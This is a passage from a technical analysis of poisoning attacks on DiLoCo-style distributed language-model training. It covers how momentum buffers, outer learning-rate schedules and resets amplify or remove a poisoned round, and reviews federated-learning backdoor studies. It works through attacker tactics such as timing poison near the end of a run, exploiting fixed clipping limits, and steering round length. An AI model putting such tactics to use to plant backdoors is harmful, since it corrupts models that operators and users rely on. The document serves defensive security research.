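The honest reaction also changes the comparison between runs with and without momentum. If the weights eventually return to where they would have been, the honest reactions must add up to −e to cancel the attacker's contribution. Each reaction opposes the current displacement and is D times its size, so the signed displacements over all rounds add up to e/D. This sum does not depend on η or μ. Momentum makes the disturbance larger but shorter, and the displacements of opposite sign during the overshoot offset the remaining difference.

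If an attacker sends e in every round, the displacement reaches a limit of the same size. The weights stop moving once the honest pull equals the attack, at a displacement of e/D, which is 20e for D = 0.05. Outer momentum doesn't change this limit, but the weights get there sooner. After ten poisoned rounds, the displacement is 21e with momentum and 6e without. With momentum, it then peaks at 26e before falling back to the limit. The displacement grows without limit only if D is zero.

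### Why the type of momentum matters

The quick recovery at D = 1 depends on DiLoCo's Nesterov momentum. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyses linear regression with one optimizer inside the round and another outside it. The outer optimizer acts on D, the progress along each direction during a round, rather than directly on the curvature of the loss.

Under classical (heavy-ball) momentum, once a direction starts to oscillate, its swings shrink by a factor of √μ per round, whatever the value of D. At μ = 0.9 this factor is 0.95, so the swings take 13 rounds to halve. The directions in which local training makes the fastest progress can thus become the slowest to settle in the outer loop. Under Nesterov momentum the factor is √(μ(1 − ηD)), which falls as D rises and is 0.52 for μ = 0.9, D = 1 and η = 0.7.

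The difference arises because Nesterov momentum gives extra weight to the newest pseudo-gradient, and so to the honest workers' reaction. Under classical momentum, older pseudo-gradients dominate the step. After a poisoned round at the same settings with D = 1, classical momentum gives displacements of 0.70e, 0.84e, 0.38e, −0.30e and −0.70e. By the fifth round the weights are displaced as far as in the first, but in the opposite direction, while Nesterov momentum has reduced the displacement to 0.04e.

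The advantage shrinks when honest workers pull weakly. At D = 0.05 the two factors are 0.93 and 0.95, and at D = 0 both kinds of momentum end at 7e. Agarwala derived the momentum results assuming no random noise and a loss with fixed curvature. The no-noise assumption matters because the pull of real workers varies from round to round.

### Noise gain and noise budget

Workers draw different minibatches in every round, so D is random, and the error this causes grows with the displacement. The average displacement can then shrink towards zero while the mean squared displacement grows without limit. In an eight-dimensional regression example by Sharma and colleagues, all 4,000 simulated runs diverged even though the average dynamics were stable.

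The noise gain is the sum of the squared displacements that a single random kick causes over all later rounds. Such a kick enters the weights and the buffer exactly as a poisoned pseudo-gradient does, so the sequences above also determine the noise gain. When D averages 1, the gain is 1.9 at μ = 0.9 and 0.54 without momentum. When D averages 0.05, it is 57 at μ = 0.9 and 7.1 without momentum.

The displacement from one kick increases the noise in the next round, which adds more displacement. Training is stable if this loop weakens with each pass. The noise budget is the factor by which the noise could grow before the loop sustains itself, so a stable setting has a budget above one. For a single direction with D averaging 1 and η = 0.7, the formula gives a maximum variance for D of 1.86 without momentum but only 0.52 at μ = 0.9.

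Sharma and colleagues prove that raising μ at a fixed η never enlarges the budget, in any number of dimensions and for any noise distribution. The proof treats the displacements after one kick as the coefficients of a power series in z, in which momentum appears only through the expression (1+μ)z − μz². Lowering μ is equivalent to replacing z in this expression with a function that maps the unit disc into itself and keeps its centre fixed. By Littlewood's subordination principle, this replacement can't increase the sum of the squared coefficients, which is the noise gain. Lowering momentum therefore never makes a stable run unstable.

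This result, like the claim that momentum multiplies a poisoned round by ten, depends on holding η fixed. Holding the effective outer rate at 7 instead reverses the order in at least one case. In a direction where D averages 0.05, μ = 0.9 with η = 0.7 tolerates about 1.5 times as much variance as η = 7 without momentum, by the same formula.

Two other settings affect the budget:

- Averaging over W workers divides the noise by W but leaves the average pull unchanged. In one regression example with η = 1.5 and μ = 0.9, training needed three workers to be stable. If the average dynamics are themselves unstable, no number of workers is enough. An operator that expels workers after an attack uses up some of this margin.
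- The inner batch size decides what longer rounds do. Above a certain threshold, the noise dies out as H grows, and training becomes stable as long as the average dynamics are. Below the threshold, the noise grows with H until no outer rate or momentum can keep training stable, and the number of workers needed to compensate can rise exponentially.

Splitting a fixed total batch among more workers never improves stability in this model. Raising the inner learning rate raises the batch-size threshold, so an operator who wants longer rounds may need larger batches on each worker or a lower inner learning rate.

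### Tests on networks

To test these predictions, Sharma and colleagues started pairs of runs from nearly identical weights, trained both on the same minibatches and measured whether the distance between them grew or shrank. This is close to the paired experiment needed to study a poisoned round, although here the difference starts in the weights and the momentum buffer starts empty.

The experiments used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a fully connected one and a ResNet-20, and four Pythia language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. On the fully connected network, as μ rose at a fixed η, the effect switched at most once from shrinking the distance to enlarging it. Adding workers never enlarged the distance. Longer rounds helped at inner batch sizes of 8 and 16 but hurt at 1 and 2. Results were largely the same on the other networks. Across all the experiments, 241 of the 244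 predicted orderings held after both 10 and 20 outer steps.

The effect on the training loss was less consistent. With one worker, 14 inner steps on batches of four, η = 0.5 and μ = 0.6, the average loss of the fully connected network roughly tripled over 400 outer steps. The effective outer rate was only 1.25, so even a low rate can be too high for small, noisy batches. Adding a second worker stopped the rise. On Pythia-70m, the loss fell over 100 outer steps at every setting tested, because ordinary progress outweighed the harm from the instability. An operator who watches only the loss could therefore miss that small disturbances are growing.

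All these tests used plain SGD inside the round, even for Pythia, which its developers had trained with Adam. DiLoCo uses AdamW, under which the pull is not simply proportional to the displacement, and the model may recover faster than under SGD along directions with small but steady gradients.

AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also keeps D above 0. With an inner learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a round of 500 steps removes 2 per cent of any difference between two runs, even if the training data have no effect on that difference. At D = 0.02, the displacement peaks at 3.4e, about half the 7e it approaches at D = 0, and then shrinks. With rounds of 30 steps, the decay removes only 0.12 per cent per round, and the displacement still reaches about 6e. The quadratic models used by Sharma and colleagues and by Agarwala do not include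 weight decay.

### Random noise and a chosen error

In the linear model, a stable run eventually recovers from any single disturbance, random or malicious, in every direction where the data produce some pull. Along a given direction, a malicious disturbance also produces the same size of response as an equally large random one.

Random noise is only a partial substitute for an attack, because an attacker can repeat an error with the same sign. In a direction with D = 0.05, independent errors of size e in every round typically leave a displacement of 7.6e, compared with 20e for a constant error. With D = 0, independent errors typically add up to 65e over 100 rounds, compared with 643e for a constant error. Averaging over more workers also reduces independent noise, but it doesn't cancel an error that has already reached the combined pseudo-gradient.

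The direction of the error matters even more. Sharma and colleagues exclude directions that no minibatch affects, since errors there neither grow nor decay on their own. In their network tests, they created the initial difference by transforming a random vector with the local response of training, which keeps it out of those directions. This is reasonable for studying stability, but it omits the directions in which an attacker would most like to leave an error. For security, the tests therefore give an optimistic picture of how well training recovers.

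### Backdoors that honest training leaves in place

Research on federated learning has shown that some backdoors last for many rounds after the attack ends. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) starts from the observation that ordinary backdoors fade. After the attacker leaves, each honest update may overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor, so its chance of surviving falls with every round.

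They compared an ordinary backdoor with one placed in weights that honest updates change little. On a next-word prediction task with an LSTM (an older kind of language model), the ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50 per cent after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The second backdoor's accuracy stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. If accuracy fell in proportion to displacement, and the server added each average update unscaled, these half-lives would imply a D of about 6 per cent for the ordinary backdoor and 1 per cent for the second. The conversion is rough because a trigger's success may not be proportional to displacement, but it places the two backdoors near the second and third rows of the table.

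Newer backdoors last even longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left. Their backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 more rounds, while the Neurotoxin backdoor gradually declined. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90 per cent for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack. It explains that the backdoor adds features compatible with the honest task, so honest updates do little to remove them. That explanation fits a small D better than the idea that honest workers are merely slow to find the damaged weights.

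Results on language models complicate the explanation that backdoors last because they use weights honest clients rarely update. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in an LSTM and in GPT-2, a small transformer. On the LSTM, an ordinary backdoor disappeared within 36 rounds, Neurotoxin's within 118 and the paper's own within 166. On GPT-2, the three stayed above 50 per cent accuracy for 355, 391 and 565 rounds respectively. Yet the most durable version on GPT-2 included no step to avoid the weights that honest clients update most. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model's many parameters make overwriting less likely.

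Another possible reason is that D is a property of a direction, which combines many weights, rather than of any single weight. Honest updates can change two weights often without changing a particular combination of them. A defender who monitors only the rarely updated weights could therefore miss a durable backdoor.

These figures don't transfer directly to DiLoCo. The attackers in these four studies usually participated for dozens or hundreds of rounds, so the results show how long a backdoor lasts once planted, but not whether one poisoned round can plant it. Choe and colleagues also began their attack only after the models had converged on honest data. Honest updates are small at that stage, which helps a backdoor persist, whereas a language model in early pretraining changes much more. The server in their study averages the clients' models without outer momentum, so the displacement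 in the weights persists without a momentum buffer continuing to push them.

Momentum could still determine whether a brief attack succeeds. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, found that backdoor persistence was non-linear and depended on thresholds, and that honest aggregation alone didn't remove the backdoors. Suppose a trigger works only once the weights have moved by 2e in a direction with D = 0. Without momentum, one poisoned round at η = 0.7 moves them by only 0.7e, so the trigger never works. At μ = 0.9, the momentum buffer carries the weights past 2e two rounds later, when the attacker may have left.

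Researchers could measure D for a real backdoor with a small change to the paired-run test. They would train a backdoored copy of a DiLoCo checkpoint, replace the random initial displacement with the difference between the two sets of weights, and continue training both on the same honest minibatches.

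## How the outer learning rate and its schedule change the damage

The calculations so far use a constant outer learning rate η. An operator may instead raise it gradually at the start of the run, lower it towards the end or cut it when something looks wrong. Each change also rescales any error already in the momentum buffer.

### A change of rate after the poisoned round

Suppose an error e enters in round t, when the outer learning rate is η_t. The buffer releases the error as before, but each step now uses the rate of its own round. The total push is

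e · [η_t(1+μ) + Σ η_(t+k) μ^(k+1)], summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

With a constant outer learning rate η, the total damage is ηe/(1−μ). At μ = 0.9, the rate in the poisoned round has a weight of 1.9 in this sum and all later rates together have a weight of 8.1, so most of the damage depends on rates the operator has not yet applied.

The table gives the total push for four schedules at μ = 0.9. Its last column is for implementations that multiply the pseudo-gradient by the outer learning rate before storing it.

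| Outer rate in the poisoned round | Outer rate afterwards | Push, unscaled buffer | Push, scaled buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | stays at 0.7 | 7e | 7e |
| 0.7 | 0.07 at once | 1.9e | 7e |
| 0.7 | falls in a straight line to zero over 20 rounds, then training ends | 4.5e | 6.3e |
| 0.07 | 0.7 at once | 5.8e | 0.7e |

If a poisoned round comes just before the outer learning rate rises from 0.07 to 0.7, that round moves the weights by only 0.13e, and a check of the model at that point would find little wrong. But DiLoCo's buffer stores the pseudo-gradient without multiplying it by the rate, so it holds the whole of e. The later steps then add 0.7 × 8.1e = 5.67e, for a total of 5.8e. Had the rate stayed at 0.07, the total would have been 0.7e. A low rate at the start of training is therefore poor protection against an error that enters shortly before the rate rises. If the rate stays low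 for another twenty rounds first, most of the error decays from the buffer before the rise, and the total is 1.3e.

Cutting the rate to 0.07 after a poisoned round reduces the total push by 5.1e, but it also slows honest training to a tenth of its speed, so an operator would probably restore the rate later. If the cut lasts ten rounds, about 35 per cent of the error is still in the buffer when the rate goes back up, and the total push is 3.7e. With steady honest pseudo-gradients, those ten rounds make as much progress as one ordinary round. A cut of twenty rounds lowers the total push to 2.5e but loses eighteen rounds of progress.

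A scaled buffer follows a slightly different rule:

b_t = μ b_(t−1) + η_t s_t

w_(t+1) = w_t − (μ b_t + η_t s_t)

The two rules produce identical weights as long as the rate is constant. When it changes, a scaled buffer still applies each error at the rate of the round in which it entered, so an error e from round t contributes a total of η_t e/(1−μ). Raising or cutting the rate later doesn't change this total, and the buffer keeps moving the weights even after the rate reaches zero.

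PyTorch's standard SGD optimizer stores unscaled gradients in its momentum buffer, meaning they have not been multiplied by the learning rate. The momentum theorem in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* describes a scaled buffer, because its outer step adds μ times the previous change in the weights, which already includes the old rate. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar et al., 2021), a study of defences for federated learning, combines an unscaled server buffer with a learning rate that rises to a peak and then falls. Later steps therefore apply an error sent during the rise at higher learning rates than the one in use when it arrived.

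Panda and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a poisoned model can end up from a clean one if an attacker adds an error of size up to ρ in every round. For plain steps it is

Λ(1 + dc)^Λ ρ,

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates over the whole run, d is the number of weights, and c limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The bound allows for early errors that change every later gradient, which the push formula ignores. But 128 rounds at 0.7 give a Λ of about 90, and with c = 1/4, their value for a one-layer network, the bound is far too large to be useful for a language model. It also depends only on the total of the rates, so it can't distinguish a rise from a fall.

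### The end of a run

An error in the final round delivers only its first push, 1.33e at the usual settings, but no honest round follows it. In a direction where honest workers cover the whole distance back in one round (D = 1), one more round would have removed most of the displacement, so the final round is the attacker's best choice in that direction.

An earlier attack does more damage in slower directions because the momentum buffer needs time to act. An attacker who knows when training will stop would poison the sixth round from the end for a direction with D = 0.05, or the twelfth for D = 0.01, so that the displacement peaks when the run ends. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, the attacker would do better to poison an even earlier round.

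Lowering the outer rate towards the end weakens late errors. At a final rate of 0.07, an error in the last round moves the weights by only 0.13e. But the lower rate also scales down the honest workers' corrections. With the twenty-round decline from the table and a direction with D = 0.05, the displacement peaks at 2.4e, only slightly less than with a constant rate, and is still 1.1e when the rate reaches zero. By then, a constant rate would have carried the weights 0.7e past their proper place. For a backdoor that honest training can't correct, the decline reduces the damage over the same rounds from 6.3e to 4.5e, but it leaves more of the damage that honest training was repairing.

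Few runs stop training after the last outer step. Lidin and colleagues finished Covenant-72B by training on higher-quality data, then finetuned the model offline on 14.8 billion tokens. Such stages continue to repair the damage, but they don't repair a backdoor whose trigger is also absent from the new data.

### When only the honest updates shrink

The outer learning rate scales honest and malicious contributions alike. Each worker applies the inner learning rate during its own training steps, so that rate affects only the workers that follow it. Most language-model runs lower the inner rate over time, which shortens honest pseudo-gradients, but a malicious worker can ignore the schedule and keep sending long ones.

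Panda and colleagues describe how the learning rate schedule weakens norm clipping, a defence that shortens any update longer than a fixed limit. Near the end of a typical schedule, honest updates are close to zero, far below the limit. An attacker can then send an update exactly at the limit, which may be hundreds of times longer than an honest one, and overwrite much of the model. Honest updates are also far below the limit during warm-up, when the learning rate is still small.

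In Covenant-72B, the inner learning rate fell from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. AdamW's step size is roughly proportional to the inner rate, so a tenfold fall makes pseudo-gradients about ten times shorter. If eight DiLoCo workers kept a fixed limit on pseudo-gradient length, set to the honest length at the peak inner rate, a single attacker could submit a vector of that length throughout training. With the seven honest vectors nearly orthogonal, the attacker's contribution to the average would be 0.38 times as long as their combined contribution at the peak rate, and 3.8 times as long after the fall.

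The decay of the inner learning rate also weakens the repair by honest workers. In slow directions, the fraction D that they correct per round falls roughly in proportion to the inner rate, so a direction with D = 0.05 at the peak rate has a D of about 0.005 at the end. If an attacker sends the same error e every round, the displacement at which the honest workers' correction cancels it, e/D, rises from 20e to nearly 200e, though the run may well end before the weights move that far. Late training therefore favours an attacker even when the outer rate is constant.

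Panda and colleagues propose multiplying the clipping limit by the current learning rate. They tested this with two filters, the trimmed mean and Bulyan (which combines a trimmed mean with repeated selection of central updates), against attackers who colluded to make an image classifier mislabel chosen pictures. Under both filters, the attack succeeded on every chosen picture when the limit was fixed and on 81 to 82 per cent when it was scaled, so scaling helps but is far from a complete defence. (The paper labels the data CIFAR-10, but the figures match its CIFAR-100 results elsewhere.)

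Another of their experiments, in which devices sent raw gradients and the server applied the learning rate, supports the explanation more directly. The honest vectors no longer shrank with the schedule before clipping, and the attack's success fell from 100 to 66 per cent. After some adjustment the attack reached 100 per cent again, because honest gradients still become small near the end of training as the model has little left to learn. DiLoCo can't adopt this arrangement. Each inner step starts from the result of the one before, so workers have to apply the inner rate themselves.

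*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning, provides some evidence about the end of training because it tests attacks on models that have already converged. On CIFAR-10, norm clipping reduced the success rate of a one-round attack with greatly enlarged updates from 99.4 per cent to zero. It reduced the success rate of a persistent attack with updates of ordinary size only from 58.2 to 48.9 per cent. A well-chosen norm limit can therefore still work at the end of training against an attacker who relies on large updates. These tests don't compare a fixed limit with one that follows the learning rate.

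For a DiLoCo round, the natural multiplier would be the sum of the inner rates over its H steps. Scaling to the median length, as Covenant-72B does, is a simpler remedy because the median falls automatically as the honest pseudo-gradients get shorter. It also adjusts to unplanned changes. Lidin and colleagues held the inner rate flat for 13,500 steps mid-run because they had fewer participants than planned and needed more steps to reach their token budget. A limit computed from the original schedule would have been too tight afterwards.

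### Planting and forgetting

Dao and colleagues also varied the server's learning rate, which corresponds to η. The attackers used a fixed visual trigger, and the server averaged the updates. A higher rate made the backdoor take hold faster and succeed more often during the attack, but it also made the model forget the backdoor sooner once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to establish and lasted longer. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

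The linear model from the previous section explains this pattern. Without momentum, an error e in every round moves the weights towards the limit e/D at a speed set by ηD, and they return at the same speed after the attack. The next table applies this to a direction with D = 0.01 and the benchmark's 300 rounds of attack followed by 300 honest rounds.

| Server rate | Displacement when the attack ends | Displacement 300 rounds later |
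|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% of the limit | 19% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |

In this example the middle rate gives the attacker most of the displacement during the attack and leaves almost as much afterwards as the lowest rate does. Other values of D and other timetables give different rankings. The recommended range is a reasonable reading of one set of curves, but the best rate for another system could easily lie outside it. An operator who might release the model during an unnoticed attack would prefer a low rate, while one who expects a long period of honest training after the attack would prefer a high one.

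The benchmark's setting also differs from DiLoCo in several ways that matter here:

- The server has no momentum, so η is the whole effective outer rate. The usual DiLoCo settings have an effective rate of 7, more than ten times the recommended range. Matching that range at μ = 0.9 would mean an η of 0.04 to 0.06.
- The models have fewer than 20 million parameters, and each client trains on at most 500 examples.
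- The attack begins after the model has converged, whereas a DiLoCo run is vulnerable throughout pretraining.
- The attacker controls a tenth of all clients and poisons updates whenever the server happens to select one of them, for 300 rounds.

For a single poisoned round without momentum, a lower outer learning rate η makes the displacement smaller but longer-lasting. This helps the defender if the backdoor works only when the displacement exceeds some threshold, which a small displacement may never reach.

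### Reversing the rate where workers disagree

A server can also set a different rate for each weight, as in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020). For each weight, the server adds up the signs of the workers' updates, counting +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. If the absolute value of the total is at least θ, the server applies the average update at the normal rate η. Otherwise it uses −η, which moves the weight against the average.

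The reasoning is that a backdoor requires moving some weights in directions that honest training would not. Only the attackers vote for those changes, so the vote fails and the server moves the weights away from the backdoor. With eight workers and θ = 4, a six-to-two vote allows a normal step, while a five-to-three vote reverses it.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with the data evenly distributed, the method reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93.4 to 92.9 per cent. Coordinate-wise median and two other defences left the success rate at 99.5 per cent or higher. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the backdoor's success rate from 88.6 to 9.0 per cent, close to the 6.6 per cent measured without any attack. Because the method slowed training, Ozdayi and colleagues also tried switching it on late, when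 the model had nearly converged, and found that this could remove a backdoor already in place.

Dao and colleagues got less favourable results five years later. On handwritten characters, the method still kept most attacks' success rates at or below 0.3 per cent, but IBA, an attack that optimizes its trigger against the model, succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, IBA averaged 60.8 per cent over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and A3FL, which also optimizes its trigger, averaged 64.5 per cent. A simple fixed trigger averaged only 11.3 per cent in those rounds, but it peaked at 100 per cent and stayed above 50 per cent for 97 rounds after the attack ended. Protection that varies this much is hard to rely on if the operator can't choose which round's model to release. The method did stop one-round attacks with enlarged updates almost completely, and Dao and colleagues count it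 as one of only two defences that even partly mitigated the strongest attacks.

The vote would be difficult to use in DiLoCo. It relies on honest workers mostly agreeing on signs, but the pseudo-gradients measured in *Streaming DiLoCo* were nearly at right angles for most of training. If eight workers' signs are close to random, a threshold of θ = 4 reverses the learning rate for 71 per cent of the weights. If the pseudo-gradient values are also normally distributed, with a mean that is small compared with their noise, honest training then makes about a fifth of its usual expected progress. At θ = 2 the server reverses the rate for 27 per cent of the weights and training keeps about four fifths of its expected progress, but the lower threshold also lets more of the attacker's changes through. The convergence proof by Ozdayi and colleagues requires the probability of a reversal to stay below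 25 per cent, which neither threshold satisfies here.

Close votes also give an attacker new influence. If seven honest workers vote at random and θ = 4, the eighth worker's vote decides whether the server reverses the step for a third of all weights. An attacker who can predict the others' signs could reverse many honest updates without sending any large values.

With a momentum buffer, the reversed rate can apply to the entire outer step or only to the fresh pseudo-gradient. If it multiplies the entire step, one inconclusive vote also reverses the accumulated contribution of many earlier rounds. When honest pseudo-gradients hold steady at s, for example, the step changes from 7s to −7s. If the server reverses only the fresh pseudo-gradient before storing it, the buffer repeats that reversal for many rounds, so a wrong decision keeps acting for as long as a poisoned round does.

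### What training itself needs

Lowering the effective learning rate tends to weaken both the attack and the training. Panda and colleagues removed server momentum from a run with norm clipping, in which 200 of 10,000 devices were malicious. The attack's success fell by 61 points to about 5 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary test images also fell by 31 points, to 53 per cent. If the learning rate stayed the same, removing momentum of 0.9 also cut the effective rate tenfold, so we can't tell whether the attack failed because it depended on momentum or because the model had hardly trained.

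Theory gives reasons for high outer rates as well as low ones. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* shows that, on a quadratic loss without outer momentum, an outer rate above 1 speeds up progress where D is small. A high outer rate can therefore make up for an inner rate that is too low, but no outer rate can fix local training that diverges because the inner rate is too high. In the worst case the theory covers, outer rates below 1 do not help optimization.

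Momentum has the same enlarging effect, which may be why operators seldom set η itself above 1. In the same work's language-model experiments, the best peak outer rate for Nesterov momentum was 0.7, in a range of 0.1 to 2.0. For schedule-free SGD, an optimizer designed to work without a learning-rate schedule, the best was 2.0.

The recommended outer rate also depends on how the noise in the gradients compares with the progress still to be made. When noise dominates, as it may towards the end of training, a further bound in the same work gives a recommended rate well below 1. In a test on a 50-dimensional quadratic problem, the best outer rate fell from 1.0 to 0.1 as the noise increased. The theory assumes convex losses and identically distributed data across workers, so it is only a guide to choosing a schedule for a language model.

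The two recommendations have opposite effects on security. An operator who raised the outer rate to compensate for a falling inner rate would do so late in training, when honest pseudo-gradients are shortest and repair is slowest. Errors already in an unscaled buffer would then act at the higher rate. Lowering the outer rate to control noise would also reduce the effect of those errors.

Published runs vary the outer rate less than the theory might suggest. Charles and colleagues kept it constant in their scaling study. Covenant-72B began with a constant rate of 1. At around 110,000 inner steps (about 3,700 rounds), the loss and several other measures stopped improving, and Lidin and colleagues found that lowering the rate to 0.65 helped. They made the change to improve training, but because the run had no outer momentum, it also reduced the effect of every later message, honest or false,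 by 35 per cent. In a run with an unscaled buffer at μ = 0.9, the same cut immediately after a poisoned round would have reduced the error's total push by 28 per cent.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, adjust the outer rate and the momentum together. Their system changes the number of inner steps H during training, to save communication when workers can safely train alone for longer. It used 27 per cent fewer rounds than DiLoCo and reached a slightly lower average training loss. Because a longer round represents more training, the outer optimizer has to change with it:

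1. The system computes a ratio ρ, the sum of the inner learning rates over the chosen round divided by the sum over a round of standard length. (This ρ is unrelated to the error limit in the bound above.)
2. It sets the momentum to μ^ρ, so that the buffer's memory covers about the same amount of inner training as before.
3. It multiplies the effective outer rate η/(1−μ) by ρ, up to a maximum.
4. In some configurations it also divides the averaged pseudo-gradient by ρ before it enters the buffer.

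The system computes both sums from the same point in the inner schedule, so a falling inner rate alone doesn't raise the outer one.

If rounds double in length and the configured limits allow the full correction, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and η rises from 0.7 to 2.66. An error e then pushes the model by a total of 14e, or 7e if the system divides by ρ. He et al. do this when finetuning an 8-billion-parameter model but not when pretraining on C4, a collection of web text. A third of the push arrives in the poisoned round, compared with a fifth under the usual settings, and half has arrived by the third round instead of the sixth. Since each round is twice as long, the error lasts for about the same number of inner steps.

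A change in round length soon after a poisoned round is worse for the operator. AutoLoCo doesn't rescale the momentum buffer, so an error from a standard round isn't scaled down when the outer learning rate rises to 2.66. The lower momentum makes the error fade faster, but not by enough to offset the higher rate. If rounds double in length immediately after the poisoned one, the total push is 10.5e instead of 7e. Dividing later pseudo-gradients by ρ doesn't reduce this push, because the error is already in the buffer.

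An attacker might be able to change the round length, because AutoLoCo chooses the length of the next round from two averages over the workers, one of how far they moved and one of how well their pseudo-gradients agree. A worker that sent a vector close to the honest average would raise the measured agreement and could encourage longer rounds. One that sent a very long or opposing vector could force shorter rounds, which would undo much of the system's intended saving in communication.

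## Whether to shorten, reset or repair the momentum buffer

Expelling the worker that caused a poisoned round leaves its error in the momentum buffer. Clearing the buffer removes the error, but also the honest workers' progress stored there. Whether clearing is worthwhile depends first on how late the operator discovers the poisoned round.

### Detection delay

If the operator acts d rounds after the poisoned one, the buffer has already delivered a fraction 1 − μ^(d+2) of the total push. This again assumes that the outer learning rate is constant and that honest workers don't react to the error.

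| d | Delivered at μ = 0.9 | Still to come (η = 0.7) | Delivered at μ = 0.75 | Delivered at μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 5.7e | 44% | 75% |
| 2 | 34% | 4.6e | 68% | 94% |
| 5 | 52% | 3.3e | 87% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 2.0e | 97% | nearly all |
| 20 | 90% | 0.7e | nearly all | nearly all |

At μ = 0.9, clearing the buffer after two rounds prevents about two thirds of the poisoned round's push, while clearing it after ten prevents little more than a quarter.

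The length of a round matters as much as how quickly the operator notices the problem. Suppose a routine evaluation reveals it 1,000 inner steps after the poisoned round. If each round has H = 500 inner steps, only two rounds have passed and most of the push is still to come. If H = 30, 33 rounds have passed and the buffer has already delivered 97 per cent of the push.

If an attacker poisoned many rounds, the delay starts at the last poisoned round. After a long campaign, prompt action can still prevent a push of up to 57e.

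### Clipping before the buffer

Clipping needs no detection. The operator sets a maximum length for the combined pseudo-gradient and shortens anything longer before it enters the buffer.

Suppose the honest part of the vector has length 1, the clipping limit is also 1, and an error of length 10 is added at a right angle to the honest part. Clipping shortens the whole vector about tenfold. This reduces the error's total push from 70 to about 7, but it also removes nine tenths of one round's honest contribution. The clipped vector still points almost entirely in the error's direction, and an error small enough to keep the vector under the limit passes unchanged.

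Clipping has to happen before the update enters the momentum buffer. If the operator clips the finished outer step instead, the buffer stores all 10 units of error. Before clipping, the next step contains 5.67 units of error and 7 units of correct movement.

### Lowering μ and clearing the buffer

Once an error is in the buffer, the operator can make it fade faster by lowering μ. Cutting the outer rate also weakens the push, but the error remains in the buffer. If μ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 immediately after the poisoned round and stays there, the remaining push drops from 5.67e to 0.35e. Setting μ to zero for a single round discards the old buffer, which is equivalent to a reset.

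Honest contributions to the buffer fade at the same speed as poisoned ones. If honest workers send the same pseudo-gradient s every round, the buffer holds 10s and each step moves the weights by 7s. Clearing the buffer loses 56.7s of future movement, equal to about 8.1 ordinary rounds. The first step after the reset is only 1.33s, and the steps take six rounds to pass half their normal size. For any μ, a reset loses μ²/(1−μ) rounds of movement, which is 2.25 rounds at μ = 0.75 and half a round at μ = 0.5.

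A temporary cut in μ is a poor compromise. Three rounds at μ = 0.5, followed by a return to 0.9, lose about 7.7 rounds of honest progress and still leave 1.0e of the push. A reset loses only slightly more progress and removes the push entirely. The cut does badly because it also weakens the pseudo-gradients that arrive while it lasts.

With worker-side momentum, the operator could reset more selectively by dropping only the expelled worker's history. Resetting DiLoCo's shared buffer would lose 8.1 rounds, about 6 per cent of the original 128-round run, which is a large loss if the alarm is false.

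### Resets every few rounds

Topollai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization*, cleared the outer buffer on a fixed schedule to make training less sensitive to the outer settings. They trained a 150-million-parameter LLaMA model with two DiLoCo workers on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text, using AdamW as the inner optimizer and 12,500 inner steps in every run.

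In their main comparison, Topollai and colleagues varied the outer learning rate from 0.1 to 1.1 and the momentum from 0.1 to 0.9, once without resets and once with a reset every three rounds. Without resets, runs failed in a region of the grid with high momentum, and the problem was worse with 512 inner steps per round than with 128. Resets prevented most of these failures, and the best results stayed about as good as before. The perplexities are shown as heat maps, so the text gives no exact figure for any increase caused by resets.

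They also tuned the outer optimizer once, at H = 128, and then changed the round length. The best pair for Nesterov momentum was η = 0.9 and μ = 0.7. With these values fixed, they tried resets every 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 rounds, and the final perplexity hardly changed. Without resets, the best momentum fell as rounds grew longer, and at H = 2,048 high momentum made training diverge.

The simple estimate predicts a larger effect. With μ = 0.7 and constant honest pseudo-gradients, resetting every two rounds would leave 58 per cent of normal progress, and resetting every eleven rounds would leave 85 per cent.

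Real pseudo-gradients are not constant, because workers respond to where the weights are. If a reset leaves the weights further from the minimum, the next pseudo-gradients are larger and recover part of the lost progress. A reset can also help if the buffer was about to carry the weights too far. For example, in a direction where honest workers cover the whole distance to the minimum in one round (D = 1), the weights might start at 1, measured from the minimum, with an empty buffer. With η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, they are at −0.33 after one round and −0.46 after two. If the buffer is cleared between the two rounds, they end the second at 0.11.

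In a slower direction with D = 0.05, the weights come within 0.02 of the minimum after nine rounds. The buffer then carries them 0.31 past it. A reset after the ninth round would stop them almost exactly in place. Topollai and colleagues call this phase cancellation. For classical momentum close to one, their approximation puts the first useful reset after

K ≈ π/(2√(ηD)) rounds,

rewritten here for DiLoCo's form of the buffer. At η = 0.7 this gives about 2 rounds for D = 1, 8 for D = 0.05 and 19 for D = 0.01. No single period suits all directions, and they suggest that future work should try separate periods for separate parts of the model.

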